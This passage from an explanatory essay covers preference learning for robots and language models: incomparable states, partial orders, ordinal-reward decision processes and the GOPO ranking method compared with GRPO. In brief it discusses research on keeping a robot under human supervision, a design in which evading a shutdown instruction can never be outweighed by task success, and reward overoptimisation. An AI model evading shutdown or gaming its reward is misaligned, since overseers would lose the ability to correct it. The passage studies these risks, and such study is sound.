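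In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this problem as a game in which a robot learns a person's utility from their stated preferences. They prove that if the person is rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about their utility. Modelling this uncertainty is not sufficient, as the example of the robot with q = 5% shows.

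Asking also takes the owner's time, and some decisions can't wait for an answer. Asking helps only if the owner can imagine the outcome well enough to judge it. Someone who has never dealt with two breakages in a day may approve fast mode and regret it.

### States left unranked against each other

Sometimes the owner can't say which of two possible days is better. Suppose that on one the robot delivers urgent medicine to a neighbour but breaks a family heirloom, and on the other it does neither. The owner considers both the medicine and the heirloom important and has no rate of exchange between them. If the designer insists on an answer, the owner may choose the first day when asked on Monday and the second when asked on Tuesday.

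Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options looks irrational to the robot, because they may choose at random and later reverse their choice. A Bradley–Terry model would then assign the two days equal utility. One extra parcel would then give the first day a higher utility, so the robot would break the heirloom for one parcel. But an owner who is torn between the two days would be just as torn after the parcel was added. The designer can therefore tell indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one option and asking again.

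The alternative is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of states unranked. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* recommends either this or a probability distribution over complete orders for high-stakes decisions about people's lives. It argues that a learned utility function inherits the contradictions in human ethical principles even if it comes from human feedback. It also proves that breaking a cycle requires leaving at least two comparisons open. For example, the owner described earlier preferred (1,0) to (2,1), (2,1) to (3,2), and (3,2) to (1,0). Leaving only the last pair open doesn't work, because the other two preferences imply by transitivity that (1,0) is better than (3,2).

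A robot with a partial order still has to act. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equal, and doing research to break the tie, none of which he considers ideal. Choosing at random can also go wrong over several steps. If the robot considers some state X incomparable with both (3,0) and (2,0), it could give up (3,0) for X and then X for (2,0). Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the owner with one parcel fewer and nothing in return. The robot can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

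Benavoli and colleagues also argue for giving some instructions absolute priority. In their design for an agent that lets people shut it down, no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading a shutdown instruction. The robot's designer could give a similar priority to avoiding a second breakage, which would rule out fast mode for any number of parcels. But if the robot has to minimise the probability of a second breakage before it considers anything else, it will stay in its dock, because every trip carries some risk. Absolute priority works better for instructions that the robot can definitely follow.

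### What caution gives up

All these precautions can make the robot miss good states that nobody ranked. For example, a robot that never did anything unfamiliar would never use a new fast mode, even one that broke nothing. This is a serious objection, since one reason to build a capable agent is to get results that people wouldn't have thought of.

The loss depends mostly on how long the caution lasts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that fast mode is acceptable. Never using it gives up 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 a day on average, or about 1,300 over a year. Waiting one day for an answer gives up 3.6 once. If the owner's answers are reliable, the robot can be very cautious about an unfamiliar state at first and still get most of the benefit later. The same reasoning supports trying fast mode for one day under supervision, but only because the owner could recover from a second broken vase. In other settings,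 a first trial could do permanent damage or have a result that nobody can judge.

Marklund and colleagues likewise think continual learning about human preferences may reduce risk without giving up capability, and they leave the question of when this works to future research.

### When the order is enough

As with the original list, order is enough if the robot knows exactly where each action leads and every possible ending is ranked. It is also enough for picking the highest-scoring of N responses. Aouad and colleagues rely on this in one of their proofs. They use M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely (774 for 300,000 comparisons), then pick the highest-ranked relevant response from a random subset. When the data and the divergence budget are large, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the best possible gain. In the experiments, methods that used the size of the scores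 showed almost the same growth with data as those that used only their order.

A ranking alone was not enough on the staircase, where the outcome was uncertain, and it can also fail when rewards add up over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example that fits a robot with two speeds. Each hour, the robot can work normally for a small reward or work fast for a big one. Working fast has a 50% chance of draining the battery, and the robot then spends an hour recharging for no reward. Each hour of delay halves the value of a reward.

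| Big, small and no reward | Always work fast | Always work normally |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 16 | 18 |

Both sets of rewards have the same order, but they make different policies optimal. Working fast is better if the big reward is more than 1.25 times the small one. Weng also notes that order is always enough when every reward is either zero or one other value, because changing the size of that value without changing its sign never changes the best policy. A robot that only has to reach its destination is an example.

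For other problems, Weng suggests comparing policies with a reference point, such as an acceptable past route or the policy currently in use. The best policy is then the one most likely to produce a better reward than a random draw from the reference. This is easier to explain to an owner than a table of utilities, but the reference also determines utilities, so the designer supplies the missing strength of preference by choosing it. For example, a reference of one hour of fast work and one of normal work gives the rewards 2, 1 and 0, while one hour of fast work and nine of normal work gives 10, 9 and 0.

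Comparing policies directly, without a fixed reference, can produce cycles. Weng's example has five rewards, ranked from r₁ (best) to r₅ (worst). The first policy gives r₂ 51% of the time and r₅ otherwise, the second always gives r₃, and the third gives r₁ 49% of the time and r₄ otherwise. The first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51% of the time, and the third beats the first 74% of the time.

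Some researchers apply the same idea to language models. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn from comparisons and are therefore better at telling which response is better than at judging absolute quality, so training should use only the order of their scores. The standard method they modify, GRPO, samples a group of G responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. GOPO ignores the scores and gives the response with rank k a training signal of

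2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1),

which runs in equal steps from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst.

Choi and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, using eight responses per prompt. In the three runs they plot, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward early, after 100 to 250 steps. Other language models judged these early GOPO models better than the final GRPO models 52% of the time, so GOPO achieved about the same quality with less training. This is more convincing evidence for GOPO than its higher reward scores, which could also come from overoptimisation.

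GOPO discards less information than one might expect, because GRPO already removes each prompt's zero point and unit. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whether the difference is a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. With more responses, the two methods differ. If one response is far better than seven nearly identical ones, GRPO gives it about 2.6 and the others about −0.4 each, while GOPO spreads the seven from 1.4 down to −2, based on differences that may be noise.

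GOPO's updates are also larger than GRPO's. In Choi and colleagues' theory, the variance of its gradient is 1.7 times as high for eight responses, and the model moves away from its starting point faster. A designer who relies on the model staying close to familiar behaviour would need to allow for this.

Using only ranks limits the influence of an inflated score but can't correct a wrong order. If the robot compared eight plans and the formula scored fast mode highest, GOPO would give fast mode a training signal of 2 whether its estimated utility was 7 or 7,000.
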